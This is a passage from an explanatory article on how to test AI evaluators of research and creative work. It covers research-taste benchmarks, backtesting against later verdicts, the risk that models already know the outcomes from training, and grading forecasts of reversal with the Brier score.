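Of these three methods, group rating agreed least with reviewers and most with citations. The five methods ranked differently again when compared with the conference's accept and reject decisions, and none came first on all three targets.

The last column estimates what a method adds to the reviewers' own scores. Let a be its correlation with those scores, b its correlation with citations, and h the reviewers' correlation with citations. The adjusted correlation is

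(b − ah) / √((1 − a²)(1 − h²)).

For Elo, ah is 0.353 × 0.568, or 0.20, so its agreement with reviewers would by itself produce about two-thirds of its 0.308. For group rating, ah is only 0.14.

Group rating may therefore pick up something about a paper's prospects that reviewers miss, but the evidence is thin. The 95 percent confidence interval for group rating's adjusted correlation runs from 0.13 to 0.46, and the sample leaves out papers that nobody had cited. Seventeen months is also early to measure a later verdict. Huang and Zhou present the result as an idea worth testing.

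### Agreement with experts about research proposals

Many newer tests measure whether models have "research taste", the ability to tell which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal.

At first the researchers agreed on the better of two proposals 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion agreed with the labels 77 percent of the time.

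The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 percent of the time. The other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, which is wide with so few pairs. They included Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

*TASTE* measures agreement with a small group of experts in 2026. Nobody carried out the proposals, so it isn't known which of the preferred ones would have succeeded. The proposals also all came from a model, and experts in a study by Si and colleagues overrated a model's proposals until someone tried them.

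The filtering makes the labels more consistent, but it can't remove an error that the researchers share. Baig and colleagues found that 17 percent of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, which a conversation can fix. Another 23 percent came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Two researchers may settle such a disagreement by talking, but only an experiment can show whether they settled it correctly. A model that scores near 50 percent is probably judging badly, but when a model disagrees with a label, *TASTE* can't show whether the model made an error or had an early insight.

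Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SoundnessBench, another test of research judgment, from 1,099 real research proposals. Its labels are derived from reviewers' judgments, so it also rewards agreement with raters of the time. Baig and colleagues note that other researchers have measured research taste by citations, publication or the results of experiments. A model that trails experts when scored against expert opinion may still do well when scored against experimental results.

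### How to run a backtest

A *backtest* tests an evaluator on old cases whose later verdicts are known, giving it only information that was available when each case was first judged. For example, an evaluator could be tested on the 200 invented pairs of books from 1995 to 2004, in which later critics reversed 60 of the juries' choices.

The tester starts by choosing cases from a list made at the time, such as every shortlist from those years, including books that have since been forgotten. The tester also needs to set the waiting period and the rule for determining the later verdict before running the evaluator. Otherwise, the tester can try several dates or groups of critics and report only the one that makes the evaluator look best.

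The test should also set an information date, so that the evaluator sees only what the jury could have seen when it voted. For a research paper, this means the submitted manuscript, because the published version may contain corrections that the reviewers requested. Any search tool must return only pages from before that date. *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a similar rule for research proposals. It gives models a collection of papers frozen at 2025 and compares their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models took up tasks similar to the researchers' but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches.

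The tester then removes names and signs of later reception, including prizes, citation counts and praise printed on the cover. If the jury knew the author's name, hiding it may put the evaluator at a disadvantage, so it makes sense to run the test with and without names.

Finally, the tester scores each answer against both the jury's choice and the later critics' choice and reports the reversed pairs separately. The table gives invented results for two evaluators, P and Q, and two simple rules.

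| Evaluator or rule | Agrees with juries, all 200 pairs | Agrees with later critics, all 200 pairs | Right on the 140 upheld pairs | Right on the 60 reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the jury's choice | 100% | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| P | 89% | 71% | 93% | 20% |
| Q | 68% | 74% | 80% | 60% |
| Pick the jury's loser | 0% | 30% | 0% | 100% |

P agrees with the juries far more often than Q does. Their overall rates of agreement with later critics are nearly the same, because most of the jury decisions survived. The last column shows a large difference between them, but it is misleading without the results for upheld pairs, because a rule that always picks the jury's loser would get every reversed pair right and every other pair wrong. With only 60 reversed pairs, the margin of error on Q's 60 percent is about 12 points, even if the pairs are independent.

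Comparing evaluators with simple rules also helps show how hard a test is. When Huang and Zhou ran three of their methods on all 11,513 scored ICLR 2025 submissions, none predicted which papers would score high enough for acceptance as accurately as rejecting every paper, which was right 59.5 percent of the time. In their smaller sample, averaging five direct ratings per paper instead of using one raised the correlation with reviewers' scores from 0.396 to 0.482, so a backtest with one answer per case may underrate an evaluator.

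### When the model already knows the ending

The main threat to a backtest is that the evaluator has already read the later verdict. A current language model asked to choose between *The Greatest Show on Earth* and *Singin' in the Rain* will probably pick the second. This isn't evidence that it would have disagreed with the Academy at the time, because its training text includes decades of praise for *Singin' in the Rain*. Removing the titles doesn't help much, since the model can identify a film from a short plot summary.

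Suppose evaluator P recognizes half of the books in the backtest and has learned how critics came to see them. Its accuracy on the reversed pairs rises from 20 percent to

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 percent.

P now does as well as Q on the reversed pairs, although its judgment of unfamiliar books has not improved. The effect is probably worst for famous reversals, because people like to write about the publisher who turned down a classic or the conference that rejected an influential paper.

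Telling the model to ignore later events probably won't solve this. Guan and colleagues found that models often failed to identify which medical advice applied in an earlier year, even when the question named the year. Testers can ask the model to identify each work and describe its later reception, then drop the works it recognizes. But text that the model can't recall on request may still influence its answer. The check can also flag works the model doesn't know, and testers can measure how often this happens by including some works too new for the model to have read about.

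A more thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before a cutoff. Training data that ends in 1955 contains nothing about which films critics admired in 1995. The model has to be trained from scratch, which rules out the century models in *ProgressGym*, since Qiu and colleagues built them from Llama 3. *TiMoE* comes closer because it has a separate expert for each period.

Historical cutoffs are hard to enforce. A novel from 1952 may survive in the collection only as a 1990 edition, with an introduction about its rediscovery. Developers also have to teach the model to answer questions, and if they use modern conversations for this, the model will learn some modern judgments from them. There is also less old text, so the model will be less capable than a current one, and it may fail to predict a reversal because it reads poorly, even when the reversal was foreseeable.

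Such a model also can't show how well today's evaluators judge new work. It is better suited to comparing training methods. A developer could train two copies on ratings from before 1955, one with plain labels and one with soft labels, and see which better predicts the later reversals. This would test the corrections for doubtful labels on real reversals instead of on labels researchers flipped at random.

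Researchers can test a current model fairly if the later verdict arrived after the model's training ended. Huang and Zhou's comparison comes close to meeting this condition, because GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and the ICLR 2025 papers collected most of their citations afterwards. *ReviewGuard* reports a correlation of 0.65 on papers that first appeared after its base model's training cutoff. It cautions that this doesn't measure contamination from earlier training, and leaves a test with a historical cutoff to future work.

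The drawback is that new papers and novels have had only a year or two to be reassessed. Medicine mostly avoids this problem because a new trial can test an old practice. For example, a treatment that doctors adopted in 1995 makes a good test case if the results of its first large trial are due next month. Trial registries list studies in progress, so a tester can include every trial of an established practice whose results are due, whether they confirm the practice or reverse it.

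Research experiments give even faster results. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents read a recent paper and propose five inexpensive experiments. The researchers compare the agents' expectations with the outcome of every proposal, including those that failed. The agents were worse at judging their own proposals than at devising them.

Developers can also register forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. They would record the exact version of the evaluator, its forecasts and the rule for deciding whether each one came true. If a public forecast might affect how many people read a paper, they can publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the file and release the contents later, when anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that the forecasts haven't been altered. Registering forecasts early removes the problem of leaked outcomes, but a twenty-year forecast made in 2026 can't be scored until 2046,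 when probably nobody will use the evaluator that made it.

### Grading a forecast of reversal

An evaluator that outputs only "good" or "bad" gives no indication of which judgments are fragile. When reversal is likely, it should give a probability, a period and the evidence that would change its judgment. For a widely used drug that has never had a large trial, the output might read:

"Current evidence favours the drug. If a randomized trial of at least 2,000 patients reports by December 2031, there is a 30 percent chance that it will find no benefit. A small trial that showed no sign of benefit would raise that chance to about 56 percent."

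The last figure comes from Bayes' rule. A 30 percent chance that the large trial will fail corresponds to odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. If the disappointing small trial is three times as likely when the large trial will fail as when it will succeed, the odds triple to 1.29, which is a probability of 56 percent. Stating this figure in advance lets a doctor update the judgment without running the evaluator again, and lets a tester check whether the evaluator follows its own rule.

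The forecast is conditional on a trial because many practices, including most of the US recommendations for COVID-19, are never tested in one. If no trial has results by the deadline, the forecast should not be scored, because counting it as correct would treat a lack of evidence as support for the drug. For a novel, the forecast could be based on a future critics' poll instead, although it is much harder to say what evidence should change a judgment of taste.

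The *Brier score* grades such forecasts. Let f be the forecast probability of reversal, and let o be 1 if the reversal happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score for one forecast is

(f − o)²,

and lower is better. A forecast of 0.30 scores 0.49 if the later verdict contradicts the rating and 0.09 if it doesn't.

The score is *proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the probability it really considers correct. If the true chance of reversal is q, the expected score is

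q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when f = q. Without the squares, the expected score would be q + f(1 − 2q). The evaluator would then learn to forecast a zero chance of reversal whenever q is below 0.50.

Suppose an evaluator can pick out 50 of the 200 book pairs as risky, and 30 of those 50 are later reversed. The other 30 reversals are scattered among the remaining 150 pairs.

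| Forecast probability of reversal | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0 for every pair | 0.30 |
| 0.50 for every pair | 0.25 |
| 0.95 for the risky pairs, 0.05 for the rest | 0.23 |
| 0.30 for every pair | 0.21 |
| 0.60 for the risky pairs, 0.20 for the rest | 0.18 |

Standard training on the juries' choices would push a model towards the first row. The third and fifth rows sort the pairs the same way, but the third scores worse than a forecast that gives every pair the average rate, because its forecasts are far too confident. A test that only counted right and wrong answers would give those two rows the same score.

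The training penalty −ln(p) is also a proper score, but it has no upper limit. A single forecast of zero for a pair that is later reversed makes the average infinite, while one forecast can add at most 1 to a total Brier score. The Brier score is therefore easier to use when a test set may contain a few mistaken labels.

A useful evaluator may be hard to distinguish from one that always gives the average rate. The best forecasts in the table score 0.03 better than that rate, and with 200 independent pairs the 95 percent confidence interval for this advantage is about 0.01 to 0.05. If the pairs were not independent, the interval would be wider and could include zero. Testers can get results sooner by asking for five-year and ten-year forecasts as well as twenty-year ones. They should score each period separately, since an evaluator may be good at predicting a failed trial within five years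 but unable to predict what critics will admire in twenty.
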